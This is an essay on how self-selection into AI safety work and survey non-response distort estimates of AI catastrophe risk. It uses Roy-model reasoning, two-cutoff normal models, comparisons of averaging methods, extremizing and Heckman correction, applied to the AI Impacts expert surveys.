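So it hardly matters whether a survey of AI researchers includes the few who moved into safety. If AI researchers' estimates are misleadingly low, the cause is much more likely to be who entered AI than who left it for safety work. Departures matter more when a small group loses a large share of its members. If 20% of the staff at one company left for safety work, with the same ρ, the average estimate among the rest would drop from 5% to 3.9%.

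### What the choices do not reveal

Hotz points out that an economist sees each worker's earnings in only one country. Beliefs are easier to compare in one respect, because researchers can ask builders and safety researchers the same question. But they can't observe the estimate a safety researcher would give today after spending the same ten years building AI. Treating the difference between the two groups' averages as the effect of the work therefore repeats the mistake about fishers and hunters.

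Suppose builders average 5% and safety researchers, who make up 2% of the pool, average 25%. Selection with a ρ of 0.32 would produce this difference. The same difference would arise if belief had no effect on who joins, but working in safety raised everyone's estimate by 1.85 in log-odds. The answers would differ only in that selection slightly narrows the spread of safety researchers' estimates, from 2.4 to 2.29. A survey would need about 1,800 safety researchers to detect that reliably, and even then the result would depend on the pool's estimates following an exact normal curve.

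*The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Honore and Heckman, 1990) examines how much of Roy's theory depends on such assumptions. Most of the theory's main conclusions hold if the difference between a person's two skills follows any log-concave distribution, but few hold otherwise. Log-concave distributions, which include the normal distribution, have a single peak and no very heavy tails. Estimates of AI risk vary so widely that heavy tails are a real possibility.

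Researchers can also infer only the sum of g and h from people's choices between safety work and building AI. A worried person may choose safety work because it attracts them or because building AI puts them off. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to include people who chose neither. If worry mainly puts people off building AI, many worried people should end up in medicine, finance or other work unrelated to AI, where surveys of AI experts don't reach them.

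Comparing people with similar qualifications doesn't solve the problem either. Borjas shows that selection on visible traits can go in the opposite direction from selection on hidden ones. For example, the people who emigrate can be the most educated but the least productive at their level of education. Likewise, safety researchers and builders with the same degrees and publications could still have chosen their jobs because of their beliefs about AI risk.

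Changes in pay are more promising. If a funder raises safety salaries in one country but not another, for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs, the thresholds for choosing safety work move while people's risk estimates stay the same. How many people join as a result, and what their estimates are, would show how strongly belief affects the choice. Statistical corrections for selection need a variable like this. A raise prompted by a recent advance in AI would not work, because the advance also changes what people believe.

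## When very high estimates discourage entry

A higher estimate of AI risk may make safety work more attractive only up to a point. Someone who puts the risk at 99% may agree that no problem matters more and still decide that one more researcher won't change the outcome. If enough people reason this way, the field loses its most worried potential members as well as its least worried ones.

### The logistic success curve

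Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its safety research, plus some luck, exceeds the difficulty of the problem. If the luck follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve much like the normal one, then the log-odds of survival equal quality minus difficulty, in suitable units. Each unit of quality adds the same amount to the log-odds, however hard the problem is. Optimists and pessimists can then agree about how much a piece of research contributes and disagree only about how much is needed.

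They will still disagree about how far it changes the probability. If an effort lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by a small amount δ, the probability of catastrophe, p, falls by about

δ × p(1 − p)

because p(1 − p) is the slope of the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. With a δ of 0.1, the risk falls by 2.5 percentage points from 50%, by about half a point from 5% or 95%, and by a tenth of a point from 99%.

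The name "logistic success curve" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to him, summarises his position as saying that humanity is very likely doomed, that we should respond by maximising the log-odds of survival, and that the way to do this is to think of it as "dying with dignity". Yudkowsky has also written that he fought hardest when survival seemed closer to a coin flip, and eased off once it no longer did.

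If people join only when p(1 − p) is large enough, very high estimates keep people out as well as very low ones. Someone at 7% and someone at 93% expect the same benefit from their work, so if 7% is the lowest estimate at which people join, 93% is the highest. This kind of selection always pulls the field's average away from the pool's and towards 50%.

### Reasons to join anyway

*Success without dignity* accepts the curve but disagrees about where humanity is on it. The post argues that AI could go many different ways, even if the safety community grows little from here, and that extra effort is therefore especially valuable now. That is a reason to join for readers who find the post convincing, but not for someone who still puts the risk at 99% after reading it.

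A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* suggested an alternative to this curve, in which each doubling of total effort removes a fixed percentage of the risk, at least over some range. An effort that removes a tenth of the risk would then lower it by half a percentage point at 5% and by 9.5 points at 95%, so the case for joining never weakens as the estimate rises. The two assumptions give nearly the same benefit for low estimates but differ twentyfold at 95%. The right one probably depends on why a person is pessimistic. More effort could remove much of the risk if disaster is likely because almost nobody is trying to prevent it, but not if the problem is far too hard.

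High stakes can also make a tiny effect worthwhile. A participant in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, which is named after a thought experiment about tiny chances of enormous payoffs, argues that what matters is the chance that you personally avert doom. The participant thinks this chance is high enough because most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. Suppose one career lowers the log-odds of doom by a millionth. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 2,000 lives in expectation if the risk is 50%. If the risk is 99%, it saves about 80, and few careers save that many. But the expected number is also about 80 if the risk is 1%, so this argument encourages people with very low estimates to enter the field as well as people with very high ones.

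Pessimists might also reason as a group. The formula measures what one more person adds while everyone else's effort stays the same. If a large joint effort shifted the log-odds by 6, the risk would fall from 99% to about 20%, with most of the improvement in the middle of the curve. Someone who expects the same argument to persuade many others to join therefore has more reason to join than p(1 − p) implies, unless they already counted those people when they estimated 99%.

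Yudkowsky's answer, as *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes it, is to change the goal from "humanity survives this century" to "my actions increase the log-odds" of survival. An improvement from near zero then counts as much as an equal log-odds shift from 50%. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) makes the milder point that small differences between probabilities near zero or one can matter more than subtraction suggests. Taken literally, though, the new goal makes safety work equally valuable to someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, so it would remove the lower threshold too. It probably works better as motivation for people who already feel a duty to try.

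Some pessimists may see less value in survival. The forum post *Summary* recounts an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad that preventing a catastrophe has astronomical value only if the risk later falls to a very low level. He finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall unconvincing. Suppose the risk is p in every century and effort reduces it only in this one. Surviving this century then secures 1/p centuries on average, including this one, and the value of the effort is δ × p(1 − p) × 1/p = δ(1 − p). On these assumptions, the lower someone's estimate of p, the more valuable they should find safety work. People with low estimates are not the ones who usually join, so most members presumably expect the danger to pass or care mainly about people alive now.

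Two people with the same estimate of the risk can reasonably disagree about how useful their work is. One may say 50% because they think the outcome is finely balanced. Another may say 50% because they think the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a risk of 1%, or practically impossible, with a risk of 99%. The second person should expect about one twenty-fifth as much benefit from their work as the first. Some people could therefore become discouraged at estimates well below 90%, and others might never become discouraged, however high their estimate.

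### An average with two cutoffs

The basic model needs only a small change to include an upper cutoff. Let β be the distance from the pool's mean to the upper cutoff, in standard deviations, as α is for the entry threshold. Adding up zφ(z) from α upward gave the height of the normal curve at α. Stopping at β removes everything above it, which adds up to the height at β. Dividing by the area between the cutoffs gives

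field's mean = m + σ × [φ(α) − φ(β)] / [Φ(β) − Φ(α)]

If the reference case has an upper cutoff of 90%, a log-odds of 2.197, then β is 2.142, the heights are 0.3945 and 0.0402, and the area between them is 0.4247. The field's mean is −2.944 + 2.4 × 0.834 = −0.94, or 28%, compared with 31% without the upper cutoff. The change is small because only 1.6% of the pool is above 90%.

In the softer version of the reference case, where 2% of the pool joins, about 7.5% of the field have estimates above 90%. Removing those people lowers the field's average estimate from 25% to 19%.

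The effect also grows as the pool becomes more worried:

| Pool's average | Field's average, 7% threshold only | Field's average, 90% cutoff added | Selection gap with both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 28% | +2.00 |
| 20% | 46% | 37% | +0.85 |
| 50% | 65% | 46.5% | −0.14 |
| 70% | 77% | 53% | −0.74 |

With a pool centred on 50%, the 7% entry threshold keeps out 14% of people and the 90% upper cutoff keeps out 18%. The field's average is therefore slightly below the pool's, and a survey of the field would understate the pool's concern. Selection moves the average away from the nearer cutoff, so it lowers the average of any pool centred above 45%, the midpoint between the two cutoffs in log-odds. In the reference case it must raise the average, because the pool's average is 5% and everyone in the field is above 7%.

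Few known groups are worried enough for the reversal to matter, though the audience at Soares's Harvard talk is one. If pessimism ever became that common among AI researchers, the field's average would only partly reflect it. Between the first and last rows of the table, the pool's average rises by 3.8 in log-odds, while the field's rises by only about 1.

### Does fatalism keep people out?

There is very little direct evidence that very high estimates discourage entry. A September 2026 poll of 2,064 American adults, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), found that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk. The blog contrasts answers like these with a London march in February that drew about 300 people. It agrees with the organisers that this was the largest protest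 ever held specifically about AI safety. But the march took place in another country more than six months before the poll, and most people who worry about an issue never march over it. Fatalism would be a good explanation for the low turnout only if people who were almost certain did less than those who saw a moderate risk, and a crowd count can't be used to compare the two groups. The poll also followed public warnings from industry figures, as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) notes, so some of the alarm may have been temporary.

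*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most. The paper cites avoidance of thoughts about death as one barrier. This avoidance resembles fatalism, but people who found extinction implausible would have responded the same way.

Kestin and Soares found that as a Harvard audience's estimates of the risk rose, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. But agreeing required no action, and people who thought the situation hopeless had little reason to attend.

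*Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk*, a theoretical essay, draws on psychological research to suggest that people who face an extreme threat without knowing whether they can affect it sometimes take responsibility and sometimes avoid the subject. An upper cutoff is therefore possible, but the essay doesn't estimate how common one is.

Some forum writers describe discouragement from their own experience. *Don't die with dignity* accepts the goal of maximising the log-odds but calls Yudkowsky's framing "demotivating and depressing". *Burnout, depression and AI safety* reports that many people the author knows took weeks or months off and came back with the same problem. The post suggests hopelessness as a possible cause and says the problem was not overwork, but warns that depression can also produce hopelessness. Because these people came back, a survey that counts members would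 miss any fall in how much they work.

Commenters on *On doing the improbable* disagreed about whether people work hard on projects that will probably fail. One had heard from a couple of people at technology companies that projects there go ahead only if success is nearly certain. Another pointed to startup founders, who work very hard with less than a 30% chance of success. But most founders in the survey that Hogarth and Karelaia cite expected to succeed, so founders may work hard because they don't believe their odds are that low.

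A few prominent pessimists show that a strict upper cutoff can't hold for everyone. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the odds of doom at about 99%. By 2024, pessimism had led MIRI, the institute that Soares leads, to put policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research. It aimed to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Someone who thinks technical research is futile can therefore stay in the field and work on policy instead. But these people are known because they stayed, and nobody has counted those who reached similar estimates and chose work outside the field.

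### Looking for a missing top

An upper cutoff affects the spread of the field's answers more visibly than their average. With Z for the area between the cutoffs, the variance is

σ² × [1 + (αφ(α) − βφ(β))/Z − ((φ(α) − φ(β))/Z)²]

In the reference case, the 90% cutoff reduces the field's standard deviation from 1.38 to 1.17. The narrower spread alone is weak evidence of an upper cutoff, because a pool with a standard deviation of 2.05 instead of 2.4 would produce the same spread without one.

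The top of the range is more informative. Without an upper cutoff, 3.6% of the reference field would have estimates above 90%, and a random sample of 100 members would have only about a 2% chance of including none of them. In the softer version, that chance is below 0.1%. A survey of this size that found no estimates above 90% would suggest either an upper cutoff or a pool with few extreme pessimists.

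Researchers could tell these apart by dividing the share of the field giving each answer by the share of the pool giving it, which shows how the chance of joining changes with belief. In the softer version, that chance keeps rising, from 1.5% at an estimate of 5% to 7% at 90% and 13% at 99%. If futility deters people, it should rise and then fall. The pool survey would have to be large, because only about 21 of the 1,321 people in the reference pool would give estimates above 90%.

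A survey could also have few very high answers even if no one stayed away. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* lists "hope" among the ways people stay motivated, meaning that they come to believe they can do something that makes survival likely. If members do this after joining, their estimates fall below 90% and the survey looks as though the most worried people never joined. Temporary random variation in estimates has the opposite effect, because some people who joined at 85% will later answer 92%.

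Researchers could avoid much of this ambiguity by also asking how much the risk would fall if 1,000 more people worked on it. They should ask people who chose other work as well as members of the field. Someone who puts the risk at 95% and expects the extra researchers to make no difference fits the futility argument, while someone with the same estimate who thinks they would lower the risk to 85% has a strong reason to join.

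## How the mean, the median and the log-odds average respond

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment is before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34% among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The safety leaders' median is five times the researchers' median, but their mean is only about twice as high. Selection affects both the median and the mean, but to different degrees.

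### Three ways to summarise the same answers

The *mean* is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people, and the *median* is the middle answer. The *geometric mean of odds* is the average of the answers in log-odds, converted back to a probability. So far, we have used the geometric mean of odds as the field's average.

Suppose two experts put a risk at 1% and 10%. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses this example to show that the mean gives almost no weight to differences between small probabilities.

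The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean. If one expert is right and nobody knows which, the mean gives the correct probability. The mean also keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The mean gives each event a probability of one third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, so the three probabilities don't add up to 100%. A commenter replied with a lottery counterexample. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying.

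One advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that evidence that doubles everyone's odds also doubles the combined odds, so people can update before or after their answers are combined and get the same result. It also has a good record. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) found in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* that a formula based on log-odds beat several widely used methods on 69 geopolitical events, using forecasts from over 1,300 experts. Another commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reported that log-odds averages and medians consistently beat means on Metaculus, a forecasting site.

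The weakness of the log-odds average is that a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%. Adamczewski had this problem with AI researchers' forecasts of full automation and used the median instead, though with "very low" confidence that this was an improvement. Analysts can replace each 0% with a small number, but the result depends on the number they choose. If 5% of the reference pool had answered 0%, counting them as 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000 would lower the pool's average by 0.35 in log-odds, for example from 5% to 3.6%. The field's average wouldn't change, because nobody who answers 0% joins the field, so the selection gap would grow by 0.35.

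The median avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the answers. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle.

### What selection does to each

For the reference case, with everyone above 7% joining, the three summaries are:

| | Pool | Field | Field divided by pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 25% | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5% | 31% | 6.2 |
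| Mean | 16% | 34% | 2.1 |

Random error makes the pool's mean too high even before anyone joins the field. A person whose estimate would otherwise be 5% can be 90 points too high but at most 5 points too low. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that such error therefore pulls the mean towards 50% but does not move the median. This effect disappears when answers already centre on 50%, as they did in the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares polled.

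The mean rises by the smallest factor because high answers already dominated it. The 44% of the pool who join account for about 93% of the sum of everyone's probabilities, so leaving out the rest multiplies the mean by 0.93/0.44, or about 2.1. The factor could not exceed 1/0.44, or about 2.3, even if everyone who stayed out had answered 0%. The log-odds average has no such limit. The people who stay out average about 1%, which is far down the log-odds scale, so they lower the pool's log-odds average much more than its mean.

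This stability doesn't make the mean more accurate, since a rule that always gave 16% would be perfectly stable under selection but useless. If the best estimate on current evidence is 5%, the field's mean of 34% is the least accurate of the three summaries, and it moved least only because the pool's mean was already three times too high. If the best estimate is 16%, the field's median is still closer than its mean. The field's mean is the closest of the three only if the best estimate is above about 33%.

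The geometric mean of odds is higher than the median in this field because the hard threshold cuts off the low answers and leaves a long tail of high ones. In the softer version, where 2% of the pool joins and the correlation between belief and inclination is 0.32, the answers stay almost symmetrical in log-odds, so the median and the geometric mean of odds are both about 25%. The mean is 35%. Both versions come close to the safety leaders' 25% and 34%, so we can't tell from those two figures alone what kind of threshold produced them.

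### Two people from the pool against the whole field

Averaging works because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Two people picked at random from the reference pool are on opposite sides of 5% half the time, but this never happens with two members of the field, because everyone in it is above 7%.

The cost shows up in the expected squared error, measured in log-odds from the pool's average. For n members of the field it is the square of the selection gap plus the field's variance divided by n:

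2.15² + 1.38²/n

The error is 6.5 when one member of the field is surveyed, and surveying more members cannot bring it below 4.6. The error is 2.4², or 5.8, for one person chosen at random from the pool, and 2.9 for the average of two such people. Two random people from the pool are therefore a better guide to its average than the entire field. Switching to the median or the mean doesn't remove the gap between the field and the pool either.

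### Extremizing

Forecasters often push a combined forecast further from 50%, which is called *extremizing*. The usual method multiplies the log-odds by a number greater than 1. Baron and colleagues give a reason for extremizing that applies even to medians. Careful people who know they lack some information keep their estimates closer to 50%. If they lack different pieces of information, the group knows more than any member, and its forecast should be more confident than theirs. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2022), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremization*, note that this underconfidence affects every kind of average that stays between the lowest and highest forecasts, which includes the mean, the median and the log-odds average.

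In a study of international events with more than 2,000 recruits, Baron and colleagues found that the best value of a for the median forecast was 1.78 among self-described experts and 2.34 among the rest. The value was presumably lower for experts because they felt they were missing less information.

Extremizing lowers any estimate that is below 50%, so it can seem to correct for selection, which raises the field's estimate above the pool's. The next table shows the field's log-odds average extremized by a factor of 1.78 at three entry thresholds. The pool's average is 5% throughout.

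| Entry threshold | Field's average | After extremizing | Factor needed to get back to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 6% | 1.9 |
| 7% | 31% | 20% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 52% | 53% | None |

With a threshold of 2%, extremizing gives nearly the right answer by luck. With a threshold of 20%, where selection distorts the estimate most, it makes the estimate slightly worse. The direction in which extremizing moves an estimate depends only on which side of 50% the estimate is on, and selection has no connection with 50%.

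Some researchers think 50% is the wrong reference point. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) defines extremizing as moving a forecast further from the base rate, the probability that everyone would give before seeing any particular evidence. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one. If the base rate for an AI catastrophe were 5%, extremizing by the same factor of 1.78 would raise the reference field's average from 31% to 71%, instead of lowering it to 20%.

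The base-rate version is better justified, but the justification fails under selection. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) uses the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A person who sees one flip come up heads should estimate the chance of heads at two thirds. If two people each see a different flip and both report two thirds, the coin has come up heads twice and the right estimate is three quarters.

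Now suppose the coin is fair, 100 people each see one flip, and only those who see heads join a field. The field has about 50 members, who all report two thirds. An outsider who treats their reports as the only evidence will put the chance of heads at 98%. An outsider who saw all 100 flips would put it at about 50%.

Extremizing worked in the forecasting studies partly because those studies didn't have this problem. Baron and colleagues' forecasters attempted an average of 47 questions each, and hardly anyone would sign up for such a project because of their opinion on one of them. Baron and colleagues assume that errors are equally likely in either direction, which is plausible for that group, and they recommend testing the assumption. It clearly fails for people who joined a field because of their answer to the survey question.

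Safety researchers also read many of the same papers and talk to each other, which weakens the case for extremizing even without selection. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from close collaborators should be extremized much less than forecasts from very different sources. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that when experts share enough information, the best combined forecast can be closer to the base rate than the average is. Moving the average toward the base rate is also the right direction for a selected field, but how far to move it depends on how people joined, and their model has no entry threshold.

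### Weighting, separate reporting and the shape of the answers

If researchers also survey people outside the field, they can weight each group by its share of the pool. In the softer version of the reference case, the field averages 25% and everyone else 4.8%. A survey with equal numbers of both would average 12%, but weighting the field at its 2% share of the pool brings the result back to 5%. This works only if researchers know the field's share of the pool and if, within each group, the people who reply have the same views, on average, as those who don't.

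Researchers can relax the second requirement by weighting on individual traits. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used background data on everyone contacted, including those who didn't reply, to estimate each scientist's chance of replying, separately for each discipline. It then gave more weight to respondents whose estimated chance was low. The weighting hardly changed the main results. This method assumes that, among people with the same recorded traits, those who reply and those who don't would give similar answers.

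That assumption is much less plausible for who joins AI safety, because belief itself affects the decision. Suppose discipline, age and country account for 10% of the variation in estimates, and affect joining only through belief. Weighting the softer version's field to match the pool on those traits then removes only about a tenth of the selection gap and lowers the average from 25% to 22%. With a hard threshold at 7%, no weights can bring the average below 7%, because nobody in the survey has a lower estimate.

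Weighting can also make a survey more representative of the wrong group. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* objected that the summit had mostly invited people from one intellectual cluster, which they guessed accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed clusters that the first had left out, such as academic machine learning and campaigners for a pause in AI development. Weighting each cluster by its share of the field would better estimate what the field thinks, but everyone in those clusters has still chosen to work on the problem or campaign about it.

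Reporting each group separately requires fewer assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its 2026 panel. In one question, it asked for the chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. A single combined figure would have depended on how many people from each group took part, and would have hidden that superforecasters were the most worried about this smaller kind of harm. Separate figures are comparable only if the groups answered the same question. They still don't give the pool's average, because each group may be self-selected in its own way.

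The pool's average can also be estimated from the field's answers alone, if the only thing separating the two is a hard cut at a known threshold in a normal curve. Write M for the field's mean and V for its variance, both in log-odds. The basic model's formulas for these combine into

V / (M − t)² = [1 − λ(λ − α)] / (λ − α)²

The right-hand side depends only on α, so the survey determines α. The pool's standard deviation is then (M − t)/(λ − α), and its mean is t minus α standard deviations. With the reference field's mean of −0.80 and standard deviation of 1.38, this gives an α of 0.149, a pool standard deviation of 2.4 and a pool average of 5%, without surveying anyone outside the field.

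Small errors make the estimate unreliable. With 100 respondents, the measured standard deviation could easily be 0.1 too low or too high. If it were 1.28, the estimate for the pool would be 12%, and if it were 1.48, the estimate would be 0.9%. An analyst who assumed a threshold of 5% instead of 7% would get 19% from the same answers.

The method also works only if the cut is visible in the answers. In the softer version, about a quarter of the field is below 7%, and the answers form an almost perfect bell curve around 25%. An analyst would see no sign in that curve that anyone was missing, and would conclude that the pool's average was also 25%.

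## Correcting surveys for who joins and who answers

If a field's answers show no sign that anyone is missing, an analyst who wants to correct for selection needs information from outside those answers. People can be missing from a survey of safety researchers either because they never joined the field or because they joined and then ignored the survey.

The two filters add up if they push in the same direction. In the softer version of the reference case, the field averages 25%. If half the field answers a survey, and members' estimates correlate at 0.2 with their inclination to answer, the survey's average is 33%. An analyst who ignored the second filter would overstate the selection gap by about a fifth.

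The filters also differ in what researchers can observe. *Endogenous Sample Selection*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes cases where some people's outcomes are missing from cases where researchers can observe everyone's outcome but people chose their group. Survey response is the first kind, because people who don't answer leave no estimate. Joining the field is closer to the second, because researchers can also survey people outside it.

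### Heckman's two steps

The economist James Heckman developed the standard correction for missing outcomes. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979), he treated selection as a variable missing from a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others. If analysts can estimate the missing variable, they can add it to the regression and use ordinary methods. Heckman applied the idea to women's labour supply.

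The method starts with one equation for being observed and one for the belief. For a survey that records people's ages and pays some of them, the equations could be:

inclination to answer = a₀ + a₁ × age + a₂ × payment + u

log-odds estimate = b₀ + b₁ × age + v

A person answers if their inclination is above zero. The terms u and v stand for everything else that matters and are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and σ and a correlation of ρ. If ρ is positive, people who are unusually keen to answer also tend to be unusually worried. Among the people who answer, v averages ρσλ instead of zero, for the same reason that the field's average is above the pool's in the soft-threshold model. An ordinary regression leaves out ρσλ.

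In the first step, the analyst fits the first equation to data on whether each invited person answered, which gives everyone invited a predicted chance of answering. The analyst then uses that chance to calculate each person's inverse Mills ratio, λ, which is larger for people who were less likely to answer.

In the second step, the analyst uses only the people who answered and adds λ to the second equation as if it were another trait, like age. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and b₀ and b₁ now describe everyone invited. Method Atlas' teaching page *heckman selection model* warns that the usual standard errors are too small because λ is itself an estimate.

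In an invented example without the age terms, researchers invite 10,000 people from the reference pool and offer payment to a random half. The true ρ is 0.2, but the researchers don't know it.

| | Offered payment | Not offered payment |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer | 30% | 10% |
| λ | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Average estimate | 8.4% | 10.9% |
| Average in log-odds | −2.39 | −2.10 |

The unpaid respondents are more worried because only the keenest people answer without pay. From the paid group to the unpaid group, λ rises by 0.60 and the average log-odds by 0.29, so the slope ρσ is about 0.48. If everyone answered, λ would be zero. Extending the line to that point gives −2.39 − 0.48 × 1.16 ≈ −2.95 in log-odds, so the pool's true average is 5%.

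The uncorrected average of all 2,000 answers is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 10%. The corrected interval, from 3% to 8%, is much wider but contains the right answer.

### Why the method needs an exclusion restriction

Payment appears in the first equation but not the second. This is an *exclusion restriction*, which requires that some variable affect who is observed but not what they believe. Because the researchers assigned payment at random, the two groups held the same beliefs on average before anyone answered. Any difference between their answers, apart from chance, must come from who chose to answer. The manual for the statistics program Stata begins with an example of this form, in which one variable predicts selection but does not appear in the outcome equation.

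If the researchers had paid nobody and recorded nothing about the people they invited, everyone would have the same λ. An average answer of 10.9% would then fit a pool that averages 10.9% with no selection, a pool that averages 5% with a ρσ of 0.48, and many other combinations.

If age appears in both equations, recording it helps only in theory. The second step then has to separate age's effect on belief from its effect on who answers, and it can do so only because λ is a curved function of the inclination to answer. But for people whose chance of answering is between 2% and 16%, λ stays within about 0.01 of a straight line. The correction therefore depends on the exact shape of the normal curve, and Ding's reanalyses showed how much the assumed shape can matter.

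### Payments and logos in the AI Impacts surveys

The 2023 survey of AI researchers, on which the reference case is based, randomised who was offered payment for a few days. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the team put 20,066 email addresses in random order, then offered payment to the first 1,003 people and none to the next 1,003. The pilot began on 11 October. On 15 October, after seeing how many people in each group had answered, the team decided to offer everyone $50, including the unpaid group.

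This is a sound exclusion restriction only for answers that arrived before the offer changed. Grace and colleagues say the paid group's response rate was "substantially higher", but they don't give either rate. They have published the anonymised answers, and the forum post *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces open-source code by Adamczewski for analysing them. To apply Heckman's method, an analyst would also need to know which pilot group each person was in and when they answered.

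Even with those details, the pilot was too small. If 10% of the paid group and 5% of the unpaid group answered in time, and ρ is 0.2, the two groups' averages should differ by about 0.15 in log-odds. But with around 140 answers, the standard error of that difference is 0.43. To detect the difference reliably, the team would have needed about 67,000 people in each group, more than three times its whole mailing list.

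A larger contrast would be more practical. In *FAQ*, her October 2025 account of the survey's methods, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If 40% of people answered for a large payment and 10% answered for nothing, about 4,000 people in each group would be enough.

Heckman's model assumes that payment raises everyone's inclination to answer by the same amount, but $50 probably matters more to a student than to a professor. If students and professors also have different beliefs, the averages of the paid and unpaid groups could differ even if worry had no effect on who answered. Recording seniority and including it in both of the model's equations would reduce the problem.

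Logos are much less useful for this purpose. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI Impacts and none at all. Every logo combination had an initial response rate of 8% or 9%. She warns that this "was not a careful scientific experiment", because she changed other parts of the invitation too and favoured the versions that seemed to be working.

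If a logo doesn't change the response rate, λ is the same with and without it, and there is no line to extend. Raising the response rate from 8% to 9% changes λ by only 0.05, so a chance difference of 0.05 between the groups' averages would imply a ρσ of 1, twice the value in the invented example. A logo might also attract worried people and put off an equal number of sceptics, which would change the answers without changing the response rate. Comparing the answers people gave under each logo would test for this without Heckman's method.

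### Evidence about the people who did not answer

In the 2023 survey, 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses responded, a rate of 15%, down from 17% in 2022. According to Grace and colleagues, an analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested that about 10% is normal for mailing lists of over 20,000 people. Only about 5% of the computational linguists invited to another survey in 2022 took part.

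A survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias. Suppose the average estimate is 5% among people who answered, and the spread of estimates among everyone invited is 2.4. If the correlation between people's estimates and their inclination to answer is 0.1, the average among everyone invited is 3.5%. If the correlation is 0.2, that average is 2.4%, and if it is −0.1, the average is 7.1%.

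The team tried to keep this correlation low by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". But the invitation named the team and linked to earlier surveys, so some people could have guessed that the survey would ask about extinction.

A few researchers have explained publicly why they didn't take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because many of them took what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. Refusing for that reason would bias the results. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, didn't take part either, but only because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers, which probably wouldn't bias the results.

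Dietterich was one of only 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering anything. Most of them probably left before the third page, the first to mention extinction. About 58% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. In the worst case, where all 492 would have put it below 5%, that share falls to 49% and the median drops just below 5%. People who gave up partway matter less, because 95% of those who answered anything reached the end.

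Many more people never opened the survey, and almost nothing is known about their reasons. In 2024 the team gave them a link to explain why, and 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of the 12 gave reasons related to their views, such as not wanting long-term risks to distract from present problems. Grace thinks such motives might account for about 10% of non-respondents at most. If all of those people would have answered below 5%, and everyone else invited resembles the respondents, about 53% of the whole group would still give at least 5%.

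The team also looked up public information on 369 people who answered and 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited, which fits Mitchell's guess that busy senior people would be missing. These differences don't appear to change the headline result much, because the groups that answered less gave similar estimates or were small. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer, and respondents who had studied there gave a median of 10% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. Correcting for region would therefore raise the estimate slightly.

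Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. People who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey because of strong feelings about it. Another 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about these impacts. Even if all of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, 53% of the remaining respondents would have done so too.

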